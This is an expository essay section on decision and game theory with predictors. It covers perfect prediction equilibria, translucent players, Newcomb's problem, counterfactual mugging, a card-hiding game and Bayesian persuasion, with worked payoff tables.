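Suppose Peter can either make a deal with Mary or stay out. If he makes the deal, Mary can keep her side of it or cheat.

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Peter deals, Mary keeps the bargain | 1 | 1 |
| Peter deals, Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first. Mary would cheat, because cheating gives her 2 rather than 1. Peter foresees this and stays out, so both get 0. Peter and Mary rank the outcomes as the driver and the traveller do in Parfit's hitchhiker.

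Fourny and colleagues propose a different solution, the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Their players assume that everyone knows in advance how the game will end, and that if it were going to end differently, everyone would have known that instead. When Mary considers cheating, she therefore treats Peter's move as depending on her choice. She reasons that if she were going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and stayed out, so she would have had no chance to cheat.

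The solution comes from eliminating outcomes that could not happen if everyone foresaw them. We start with the player who moves first and apply two rules:

- Suppose everyone foresees a certain outcome. If the player has another move that guarantees her more, whatever happens afterwards, she would make that move and the outcome would not occur. We therefore strike it out.
- If every remaining outcome of one move is better for her than every remaining outcome of her other moves, she makes that move. We then go on to the next player's turn.

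Peter gets −1 if Mary cheats, but he can guarantee 0 by staying out, so we eliminate the outcome in which she cheats. Dealing can now only give him 1, so he deals. Mary has only one outcome left, so she keeps the bargain and both get 1.

The same procedure works in longer games. Suppose that Peter and Mary take turns, and that each can end the game or pass.

| Who ends the game | Peter gets | Mary gets |
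|---|---|---|
| Peter, on turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary, on turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter, on turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary, on turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, Mary would end the game on turn 4, so Peter would end it on turn 3, so Mary would end it on turn 2, so Peter ends it at once. He gets 1 and she gets nothing.

With perfect prediction, Peter can guarantee himself 1 on the first turn, so we strike out the outcome that gives him 0. Every other outcome of passing gives him at least 2, so he passes, and Mary has to pass too. On turn 3 he can guarantee himself 3, so we strike out the outcome that gives him 2. Passing now gives him 5, so both players pass again, and Peter ends up with 5 and Mary with 3.

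### What the elimination guarantees

Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite game without chance has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium if the players see all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

The proof works one turn at a time. We can never strike out the best remaining outcome for the player whose turn it is, because no other move guarantees her more. So at least one outcome survives. If outcomes survived after two different moves, we could look at the one she likes least. Her other move would guarantee her something better, so we should have struck that outcome out. Therefore only one move can survive at each turn.

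They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. If there were one, we must have struck it out on some turn because the player moving then could guarantee herself more. But the final outcome survived that turn, so it gives her at least as much as she could guarantee. The outcome we struck out is therefore worse for her.

Perfect prediction can leave a player worse off than backward induction does. Fourny and colleagues examine all 18 games in which Peter either stops or lets Mary choose between two outcomes, distinguishing games only by how each player ranks the outcomes. The two methods give the same outcome in 15 of them. In the other three, Peter does better with perfect prediction, but Mary does better only in the game about the bargain and worse in the other two. Here is one of those two, with 2 for a player's best outcome and 0 for the worst.

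| | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 1 | 2 |
| Peter goes on, Mary refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Peter goes on, Mary gives in | 2 | 0 |

By backward induction, Mary would refuse, so Peter stops and she gets her best outcome. With perfect prediction, we rule out her refusal because Peter would have foreseen it and stopped. Her only remaining option is to give in, so Peter goes on and she gets her worst outcome.

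Blackmail produces these rankings when the blackmailer is bluffing and receiving a threat is at least slightly unpleasant. An agent who knows the blackmailer is bluffing should refuse to pay, but in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium she pays.

This result is hard to defend even if we accept the theory's own counterfactual. If Mary were going to refuse, Peter would have foreseen it and left her alone, which is what she wants most. That seems an excellent reason to refuse. But the theory treats refusal as impossible, because Peter would not have gone on if he had foreseen it. If Mary could commit before Peter moved, she would commit to refusing. So the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium is not always the outcome that would result if the predicted player could commit first, although it is in the game about the bargain.

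### Players in separate rooms

The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium does not cover Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can't see what the predictor did. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) adapts the equilibrium to games in which neither player sees the other's choice.

Douglas Hofstadter had already suggested a solution, which he called superrationality, for symmetric games. If both players face the same problem and reason perfectly, they will reach the same answer, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which they choose alike. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, so both cooperate. But the argument does not apply when the players' options or payoffs differ.

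Fourny's method does not need symmetry. We find the highest payoff each player can guarantee herself, whatever the other does, and strike out every cell that gives either player less than her guarantee. We then recalculate the guarantees from the remaining cells and repeat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees each player 1, so we strike out the two cells in which someone gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, so we strike out mutual defection as well and are left with mutual cooperation.

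One of Fourny's other examples has no such symmetry. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row can guarantee 5 by choosing bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by choosing right. Only three cells give both players at least that much, namely (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, top guarantees Row 6 and left guarantees Column 8, so only the top left cell, (6, 8), remains. Both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium at bottom right, (5, 6).

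Fourny proves that the method leaves at most one cell, and that no other cell is better for both players than that one. But it may leave none. In a computer search of 12 million three-by-three games, about 9 million had a solution.

We can try the method on Newcomb's problem. The method does not allow ties, so the predictor can't have the exact accuracy payoff. Instead, we can have it rank its four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with both correct forecasts above both wrong ones.

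| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000; 4 | $0; 2 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000; 1 | $1,000; 3 |

The agent can guarantee herself $1,000 by taking both boxes, and the predictor can guarantee itself 2 by leaving the closed box empty. Ruling out outcomes that give either player less than this leaves only the two in which the forecast is correct. Of these, one-boxing guarantees the agent $1,000,000 and filling the box guarantees the predictor 4, so the solution is one-boxing with a full box.

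But suppose the predictor slightly prefers being right about two-boxers, so that the 4 and the 3 swap. The two correct forecasts again survive the first round. In the second round, we strike out two-boxing because the agent can guarantee herself $1,000,000, and one-boxing because the predictor can guarantee itself 4 by leaving the box empty. No cell is left, so the agent gets no advice from the theory.

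Under Newcomb's fixed rule, the predictor's preferences make no difference. If we model the predictor as one of Fourny's players, the case for one-boxing depends on which kind of success the predictor prefers, and that preference is not part of the usual story.

### Players who may give themselves away

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make a weaker assumption. Their players are translucent, meaning each believes the other side might detect a change of plan. For example, someone who intends to cooperate may worry that if she decided to defect instead, her face would show it.

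Suppose the agent in a prisoner's dilemma is sure that the other player will cooperate if she does. If she switches to defection, there is a probability *l* that her choice leaks to him and he defects too. Cooperating gets her 2. Defecting gets her 3 if he does not find out and 1 if he does, or 3 − 2*l* on average. She should therefore cooperate if *l* is at least 1/2.

She may be less sure that he will cooperate if she does. Let *b* be the probability that he will, and suppose that otherwise he defects whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth *b* × (3 − 2*l*) + (1 − *b*), so she should cooperate if *b* × *l* is at least 1/2.

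| Chance that he cooperates if she does | Leak probability at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |

If the chance is below 50%, she should defect even if a leak is certain. These figures agree with the 75% cutoff from Lewis's formula. In the top row, for instance, the other player's choice matches hers every time if she cooperates and half the time if she defects, for an average of 75%.

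In 2015, Valerio Capraro and Halpern used translucent players to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when, under standard theory, they should not. One of their games is the traveller's dilemma, in which two travellers who have lost their luggage each claim compensation. If their claims are equal, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets the lower amount plus a bonus, and the higher claimant gets the lower amount minus a penalty of the same size.

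Suppose the possible claims are 2, 3 and 4. A traveller expects the other to claim 4, but to drop to 2 if he learns that she plans to undercut him. With a bonus of 2, claiming 3 gets her 5 if he doesn't find out and nothing if he does, so claiming 4 is at least as good if the probability of a leak is 20% or more. With a bonus of 3, that probability must be at least one third, because claiming 2 would get her 5 without a leak and 2 with one. We should therefore expect lower claims when the bonus is larger.

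Capraro and Halpern report that experimenters have observed this pattern, and that people also cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when cooperation brings a larger benefit relative to its cost. Fourny's method does not reproduce the first pattern, since it recommends the highest claim with either bonus. People who care somewhat about each other's payoffs would also cooperate more when cooperating did more good, so translucency is not the only possible explanation. The experiments do not show directly that anyone feared a leak.

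Halpern and Pass also have a more general test that does not require a leak probability. As Fourny explains it, a strategy fails if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield from 0 to 2 and defecting from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so both strategies pass. Both choices in Newcomb's problem pass for the same reason, so the test allows one-boxing but gives no reason to prefer it.

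### Factoring the probabilities

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* does not ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. It asks which probabilities each side can set. Let *c* be the agent's choice and *f* the forecast. We can write the probability of any combination of the two in either of these ways:

- *P*(*c*, *f*) = *P*(*c*) × *P*(*f* given *c*)
- *P*(*c*, *f*) = *P*(*f*) × *P*(*c* given *f*)

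Both formulas are true of any set of probabilities. For example, if the agent is equally likely to make either choice and the forecast is right 90% of the time, both formulas give each correct combination a probability of 45% and each incorrect one 5%.

Wolpert and Benford get their two games by drawing each formula as a Bayes net, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another shows that we specify the probabilities of the second given the first. In the one-boxer's net, the arrow runs from the choice to the forecast. The agent sets *P*(*c*), and the predictor sets how likely each forecast is given each choice. In the two-boxer's net, the arrow runs the other way, so the predictor sets *P*(*f*) and the agent sets *P*(*c* given *f*). Since she doesn't know the forecast, she has to make this probability the same for both forecasts, and her choice is then independent of the forecast.

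The two nets differ in whether the agent can affect the predictor's accuracy. In the two-boxer's game, if she takes both boxes with probability 3/4, no forecast can be right more than 75% of the time. In the one-boxer's game, she has no effect on the predictor's accuracy.

Wolpert and Benford consider three ways to merge the games:

- Each side has all the powers it has in either game. This is impossible, because a perfect predictor's accuracy and the agent's choice would together determine *P*(*f*), which the predictor is also supposed to set freely.
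- The agent has her powers from the one-boxer's game and the predictor has its powers from the two-boxer's. This just gives the two-boxer's game again.
- The agent has her powers from the two-boxer's game and the predictor has its powers from the one-boxer's. This is also impossible, except in special cases.

The last combination fails because a choice that could go either way can't be independent of a forecast that is better than a coin toss. If the forecast is right with probability *a* for either choice and the agent takes both boxes with probability *z*, the odds that she takes both are *az* to (1 − *a*)(1 − *z*) after a two-box forecast and (1 − *a*)*z* to *a*(1 − *z*) after a one-box forecast. Her choice is independent of the forecast only if these odds are equal, which requires *a* to be 1/2 unless *z* is 0 or 1.

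A later correction to this proof leaves out the odds. By the rules of probability, if the choice is independent of the forecast, the forecast is independent of the choice. Two-boxers assume this independence, while one-boxers assume that the forecast is very accurate and therefore depends on the choice. These assumptions contradict each other, so they can't both describe the same game.

The corrected proof is simpler, but its step from accuracy to dependence is valid only if the agent might make either choice. Wolpert and Benford's own proof includes this condition.

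They also describe a variant in which the agent decides which game to play. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxer's game is worth $1,000,000 to her. The two-boxer's game is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability of a one-box forecast. She should therefore choose the two-boxer's game only if that probability is above 99.9%.

Wolpert and Benford show that if the forecast's accuracy is fixed, the agent cannot be free to choose independently of the forecast. But this does not settle what would have happened if a particular one-boxer had taken both boxes. The probabilities of 45% and 5% are consistent both with a predictor that would have foreseen that choice and with one that would have made the same forecast and been wrong.

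### Would Peter have stayed out?

The standard objection to perfect prediction is that its counterfactuals are false once the other player has moved. When Mary decides whether to cheat, Peter has already made the deal. If she cheats, she gets 2, and he can no longer stay out.

Fourny states the disagreement in terms of possible worlds, following Lewis. "If Mary cheated, Peter would have stayed out" is true if Peter stays out in the world most like ours in which Mary would cheat. The objector thinks that in this world Peter still makes the deal and his forecast is wrong, while the defender thinks that the forecast is right and Peter stays out. Fourny holds that Newcomb's problem does not specify which comparison of worlds to use.

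The usual reply to the objection is that the dependence is not causal. Fourny and colleagues argue that a choice and its forecast can depend on each other without either causing the other, as the results of measurements on two entangled photons can. They do not claim that Mary can change the past. But the comparison with photons is less helpful than it looks, because a physicist can choose what to measure on one photon but not the result, whereas Mary does choose whether to cheat.

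They also say that counterfactual dependence amounts to statistical dependence if we treat choices as random events. The smoking lesion case shows that statistical dependence is not enough. Smoking and cancer are statistically dependent there, but a smoker who had abstained might still have had the lesion. Fourny's later paper avoids this problem by distinguishing the two kinds of dependence, but it then has to assume the counterfactual link that the objector denies.

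Like a two-boxer, the objector can accept that Peter would have refused the deal if Mary had been going to cheat, but deny that this gives her a reason to keep her side of it once he has agreed.

Fourny and colleagues also reply that the players need not be perfect predictors as long as they believe they are. Someone who thinks others can predict her may well keep a bargain that she could profitably break, and Fourny suggests the theory as a model of this kind of honest behaviour. It may be a good model, but it describes how people act on a belief without showing that the belief is true. A player who stopped believing it would have no reason to keep her bargains.

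Fourny and colleagues suggest that players who do not share the belief use the equilibrium to choose the terms of a binding contract. Mary would then keep her side because the contract bound her, and neither she nor Peter would need to rely on the disputed counterfactual.

Modelling the players as translucent can avoid the objection if their plans leak early enough. If Mary's face might reveal her plan to cheat before Peter decides whether to make the deal, that plan could cause him to stay out, and even a purely causal reasoner should take that into account. A leak after he has made the deal can't affect that decision.

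## Predictions about situations that never arise

Newcomb's predictor forecasts a choice that the agent later makes. Some predictors instead forecast what she would do in a situation she may never face, and reward her for what she would have done if the situation doesn't arise. The best-known is the counterfactual mugger, which Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on LessWrong.

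A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. She learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | $4,950 |
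| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains her nothing, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov points out that if she had known about the deal beforehand, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 to someone else if she refused to pay, but in his story she doesn't learn of it in time.

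One-boxers leave with more money than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but here everyone Omega asks for money is better off refusing. Even an evidential agent, who takes one box there, refuses to pay here. She already knows the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence that she will get $10,000.

### What would Omega gain?

Omega's behaviour is simple when modelled as a response rule. But if Omega is a player who cares only about money, it will keep the $10,000 after heads rather than give it away. An agent who knows this has no reason to pay after tails, even if she could choose her policy in advance. Omega's promise is then no more credible than the blackmailer's threat to expose someone who refuses him.

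It would help if Omega made a binding promise to pay anyone it predicts would have paid, but it could still keep its money by predicting that nobody would have. If the coin lands heads, Omega doesn't ask the agent for $100, so she can't prove the prediction wrong. The promise would also have to commit Omega to an honest prediction, perhaps by having someone else make the prediction.

Omega would not make such a promise for money, since it would lose $4,950 on average to each agent with a policy of paying. It could make an average of $5 by instead asking for $100 after tails and paying $90 after heads. The agent might welcome these terms if she needed money more after heads, for instance because heads meant that her house had burned down. Omega would then be an insurer, with a good reason to offer the promise but also to break it once the coin had landed heads.

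Giving Omega the accuracy payoff has the same problem as the promise. After heads, the agent does nothing that could show whether Omega's forecast was correct. We could let the payoff depend on her policy, much as Weber lets his predictor's payoff depend on a mixed strategy, but then someone has to find out her policy.

### One forecast for both cases

A variant from a LessWrong discussion avoids this difficulty by having Omega make its forecast before anyone knows the outcome. It replaces the coin with the ten-billionth digit of π, which nobody can compute yet but everyone will be able to compute later. Omega first chooses a probability *p* that the agent will pay if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay Omega $1. If it is even, Omega gives her $10 with probability *p*.

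The commenter allows Omega to be either a forecasting system that follows a rule or a player, in this case a causal decision theorist whose utility function makes the honest *p* the best choice. Omega arrives at the same *p* either way.

The comment does not give the utility function, but a scoring rule can supply it. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega loses (1 − *p*)² if the agent pays and *p*² if she doesn't. If Omega thinks she will pay with probability *s*, its expected loss in that case is

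*s* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*) × *p*² = (*p* − *s*)² + *s* × (1 − *s*).

This is lowest when *p* = *s*, so Omega does best by stating its honest estimate. That estimate is checked against the agent's behaviour when the digit is odd and determines her reward when it is even.

Omega must still be bound to make the payment, and it must not care about the $10. Suppose that it does care, and that a loss of 1 under the scoring rule is as bad for it as losing $100. Against an agent who is certain to pay, it then minimises

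0.5 × 100 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.5 × 10 × *p*,

which is lowest at *p* = 0.95. Her policy of paying is then worth $4.25 on average instead of $4.50. The more Omega cares about accuracy compared with money, the closer it comes to following the rule.

### A card game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which the predictor doesn't have to promise anything or give anything away. The agent receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to the predictor, who can't see her face. The predictor then states a probability *p* that the card is high. It loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high, so it does best to state its honest estimate. The agent loses *p*² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants the estimate to be as low as possible.

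Suppose her card is low. If she shows it, the predictor predicts 0 and she loses nothing. But if she would always show a low card, the predictor can infer that a hidden card is high, so she would lose a dollar whenever her card was high.

| Policy for a low card | Loss if the card is low | Loss if the card is high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show it | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show it | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

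Hiding a low card is like paying the mugger. It costs the agent $0.25 now, but the same policy would have saved her $0.75 if the card had been high. Demski and Garrabrant call the two problems equivalent, and they are for the agent, but the predictor's behaviour is easier to explain in the card game. When an agent who never shows her card has a high one, the predictor says 1/2 because that is its honest estimate without knowing the card.

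People who need to keep secrets face this problem too. If a press officer denies every false rumour and says "no comment" only when a rumour is true, reporters will soon learn that "no comment" means yes. To avoid confirming the true rumours, the officer must also refuse to comment on some false ones, even though denying them would be better in the short term.

The agent can also randomise. Suppose she shows a low card with probability *x* and never shows a high one. A hidden card is then high with probability 1/(2 − *x*), and she hides her card with probability (2 − *x*)/2. Her average loss is therefore

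(2 − *x*)/2 × 1/(2 − *x*)² = 0.5/(2 − *x*).

| Chance that she shows a low card | Estimate for a hidden card | Agent's average loss | Predictor's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 50% | 67% | $0.33 | $0.17 |
| 90% | 91% | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| 100% | 100% | $0.50 | $0 |

The two losses always add up to $0.50, so whatever the agent saves by keeping her card secret, the predictor loses.

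### When the predictor has to infer the policy

The table assumes that the predictor knows *x*. If the predictor is an ordinary player in a game, it doesn't see her policy. Its beliefs about her policy are correct in equilibrium, but if she secretly changes it, the predictor's estimate for a hidden card stays the same.

In that case, the agent always shows a low card. If the predictor's estimate for a hidden card is above 0, she loses something by hiding a low card and nothing by showing it. The estimate can't be 0 in equilibrium, because she would then hide every high card, and a hidden card would sometimes be high. Since she shows every low card, the predictor's estimate is 1 when it sees no card, and her average loss is $0.50.

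Choosing her policy before she looks at the card does not help if the predictor can't see her choice. If the predictor's estimate for a hidden card is fixed at *p*, she loses *p*² on average by never showing a card, and half as much by showing low cards. When *p* is 1/2, for example, she loses $0.25 on average under the first policy and $0.125 under the second.

It also doesn't help her if the predictor can see her policy but she decides only after looking at her card. If she considers only the effects of her act, she will show a low card, and the predictor will know that she would. She keeps the secret only if she chooses her policy before looking at her card and the predictor sees that policy.

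| | Predictor sees her policy | Predictor infers her policy |
|---|---|---|
| She settles it before looking at her card | Hides a low card, average loss $0.25 | Shows a low card, average loss $0.50 |
| She decides after looking | Shows a low card, average loss $0.50 | Shows a low card, average loss $0.50 |

Scoring the predictor for accuracy therefore leads it to the right estimate for any policy it knows about, but doesn't reveal which policy she has. A predictor that cared only about its score would prefer not to know her policy if she would respond by hiding her low cards, because its average loss would rise from zero to $0.25.

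She can keep the secret even if the predictor only sometimes sees her policy. Suppose it sees her policy with probability *w* and otherwise assumes that she never shows a card. If she shows 1% of her low cards, she saves about an eighth of a cent on average when the predictor doesn't see her policy, and loses about the same when it does. Never showing a card is therefore her best policy if *w* is at least 1/2.

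She could also keep the secret if showing a card cost her more than a dollar, because she would then never show one. The predictor could work this out without seeing her policy, and her average loss would be $0.25.

### Apples in a box

Economists had studied the same kind of inference decades earlier. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number.

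Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing. In the card game, the predictor knows that the agent has a card and could have shown it, so it treats a hidden card as high.

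But unlike the apple seller, the agent loses more on average from disclosure. If buyers pay for the number of apples they expect, a seller gets the same average price whether or not the buyers can work out what is in each box. Disclosure would also make no difference to the agent's average loss if she lost *p* dollars instead of *p*². She would lose $0.50 on average under every policy, and would have no reason in advance to want secrecy. Squaring the estimate makes secrecy valuable because she then loses more from one estimate of 1 than from two estimates of 1/2.

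### Choosing what others will learn

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who has an interest in the outcome and can commit to a way of gathering information. A receiver sees that choice, and the sender can't conceal the result. The receiver is thus like a predictor that knows the agent's policy.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses an investigation that always implicates the guilty and also implicates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60, because each of them is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

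Now suppose the prosecutor cannot make such a commitment but already knows the truth, and can either prove it or stay silent. He then proves guilt whenever he can, so the judge treats silence as a sign of innocence and convicts only 30 defendants. As in the card game, the person who can commit to revealing less does better.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender does best to reveal nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief. Roughly, this means the sender prefers the receiver to hold a middling belief rather than gamble between extreme beliefs with the same average. If the payoff is convex, the sender has the opposite preference and does best to reveal everything. We can see both cases by changing what the agent loses in the card game.

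| What she loses, in dollars | Average loss if she never shows a card | Average loss if she shows low cards |
|---|---|---|
| *p*² | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| *p* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √*p* | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the predictor has to infer her policy, she shows low cards in all three games. In the first, this costs her an extra $0.25 on average. In the other two, she would do no better if the predictor could see her policy, so we can replace the original predictor with an ordinary player without making her worse off.

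In the original game, $0.25 is also the best she can hope for. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* observes that no other way of communicating gives a sender a higher equilibrium payoff than Kamenica and Gentzkow's, so she can't improve on it with a cleverer system of hints. (*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) asks when commitment makes a sender strictly better off.)

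Senders sometimes do just as well without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs tests in private and chooses which results to reveal, and identifies a condition under which the sender's best equilibrium is as good for the sender as full commitment.

Something similar can happen even if the sender knows the truth from the start. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of case, numbered 1 to 10, and the defendant is guilty in the first three. The prosecutor can't lie, but he can be vague. Whenever it is true, he says the case is "one of the first six kinds". The judge thinks guilt is as likely as innocence and convicts, so 60% of defendants are again convicted. The prosecutor has no reason to say more about guilty defendants, because the judge already convicts them. In the card game, an agent with a low card does have a reason to say more,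 because any lower estimate saves her money.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the effect of partial commitment in the laboratory. A sender announced a plan for what to tell the receiver. The plan applied with a known probability, and otherwise the sender could secretly revise it after learning the facts. In the card game, if an agent's plan to hide low cards applied 80% of the time, she would show them the other 20% of the time and lose about $0.28 on average.

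In theory, senders who can conceal facts but can't lie should reveal less when their plans are more binding, and on average the participants did. But some seemed "commitment blind", meaning they chose the plan they would have chosen without any commitment. Such a person would show a low card even if the predictor could see her policy. Fréchette and colleagues also cite experiments in which receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. If the predictor were like those receivers, hiding a high card would cost less than a dollar.

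### After the coin has landed

None of this settles whether the agent should pay the mugger. Someone who refuses can accept that paying was the better policy and that she would have bound herself to it if she could. But she didn't bind herself, and she now knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost her $100 and benefit nobody who exists.

In the comments on Nesov's post, one commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells the agent that it would have given her $10,000, but she refused to pay in its simulation. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, she should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objected that the two results are no longer equally likely once Omega has asked for the money.

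A third commenter compared the mugging to a lottery ticket. A friend buys the agent one of the last two tickets for $100 while she is out, knowing that one of them wins $10,000. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Several people thought she should pay him. But she will see her friend again and may want similar favours from him, and he would presumably have given her the prize without first asking whether she would have paid for a losing ticket. The case shows that people will pay for a chance that has already failed, but for ordinary reasons that do not apply to Omega.

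A different objection is that paying is not the best policy, even though the agent should choose a policy in advance. Suppose there might also be a "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega and nothing to anyone who would pay. If *n* is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *n* × $10,000. Paying is then the better policy only if *n* is below about 33%.

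Defenders of paying reply that Omega has appeared and No-mega has not. But if the agent may use that evidence, she has to explain why she may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails. A more consistent reply is that Omega was at least twice as likely as No-mega from the start, although it is hard to see how anyone would establish that.

These replies are based on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, the agent does whatever she would have committed to before she learned the facts, so she pays the mugger and hides a low card from a predictor that knows her policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that causal decision theory would prescribe essentially the same way of choosing policies in advance. A causal agent who can still influence Omega's forecast wants her later self to pay, but that later self refuses.

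*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes she must make to act as she would have committed to act. She must choose a rule for acting instead of a single act, and ignore what she has observed when she evaluates the rule. In the card game, she must also treat the predictor's estimate as depending on her rule. If she takes the estimate as fixed, then even before she looks at her card, she will prefer a rule of showing low cards.

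As in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent who cares about the real agent's money has a reason to pay if she might be a simulation run by the predictor. Suppose Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails. She then has an even chance of being the simulation, so paying has an expected gain of $5,000 and an expected cost of $50. She loses this reason to pay if Omega predicts her choice by judging her character, without simulating her.

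In another version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This version seems to favour paying more strongly, because it avoids the complaint that people who pay end up poorer. But someone who would pay only after heads gets $10,000 if the coin lands tails, $100 more than someone who always pays. So the agent's willingness to pay after tails still benefits her only if the coin lands heads.

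Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, questions whether we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do on average. In his example, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then publicly chooses up or down. A demon that can predict her plan, but can't see the coin, guesses how it landed and gets a payoff of 1 if it is right. She should go up after heads whatever the demon does, so only her choice after tails is in question.

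| Her plan after tails | Average payoff after heads | Average payoff after tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| Go down | 40 | 44 | 42 |

If she always goes up, the demon learns nothing about the coin and has to guess. This helps her after heads, when a wrong guess is worth 400 to her. An evidential agent who has seen tails expects 44 from going down and 34 from going up, so she goes down and does worse overall than if she always went up. According to some causal theories, she should go up. Going up after tails can be an equilibrium even if the demon only infers her plan, whereas hiding a low card cannot. If the demon expects her to go up and she goes down instead, it guesses at random, and her average payoff after tails falls from 34 to 22.

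Weatherson does not conclude that the evidential agent is mistaken. If the payoff of 400 were only 50, always going up would average 39.5, which is less than 42. But that payoff is available only after heads, so changing it does not affect what she can get from either act after tails. In his view, asking which theory would have been best to adopt at the start is different from asking what to do now, at least for people who judge acts by their consequences. He leaves open whether people who choose whole policies, who are the ones who would pay the mugger, may use such comparisons.

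Demski and Garrabrant point out a further difficulty. An agent can follow the policy she would have chosen in advance only if her earlier self could have foreseen every situation she might face. That is easy in the card game, which has two cards and two possible actions for each. But a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, and her earlier self has no policy for those.

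## The predictor as an opponent

An agent who can't work out what a predictor will do can plan for the worst. She can treat the predictor as an opponent whose payoff is the negative of hers, and choose the option that does best against it. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

### An opponent never fills the box

In Newcomb's problem, planning for the worst gives the following results.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Worst case |
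|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Filling the box costs the opponent $1,000,000 whichever boxes the agent takes, so the opponent leaves it empty. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The opponent would leave the box empty whether it saw her choice, saw a noisy signal of it or saw nothing. With the accuracy payoff, by contrast, the solution depended on what the predictor could see.

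This opponent leaves the box empty for one-boxers as well as two-boxers, so it follows only the second line of Newcomb's rule. An opponent that foresees the agent's act will follow a response rule only if each response in the rule is the worst one for her. Newcomb's rule doesn't meet this condition, because it rewards one-boxers. Death's rule in Death in Damascus does, because the worst thing Death can do to the agent is go to the city where she will be.

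We could restore the rule by fining the opponent for wrong forecasts. Leaving the box empty against a one-boxer saves the opponent $1,000,000, so it will fill the box if the fine is larger. Against a two-boxer, it leaves the box empty with or without a fine. The fix in infra-Bayesian decision theory is similar, except that the fine is paid to the agent.

### The worst permitted outcome

Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe. In an interview with Daniel Filan, she gives predictors as an example. If a predictor can simulate everything the agent does, the agent can't also have a complete model of the predictor.

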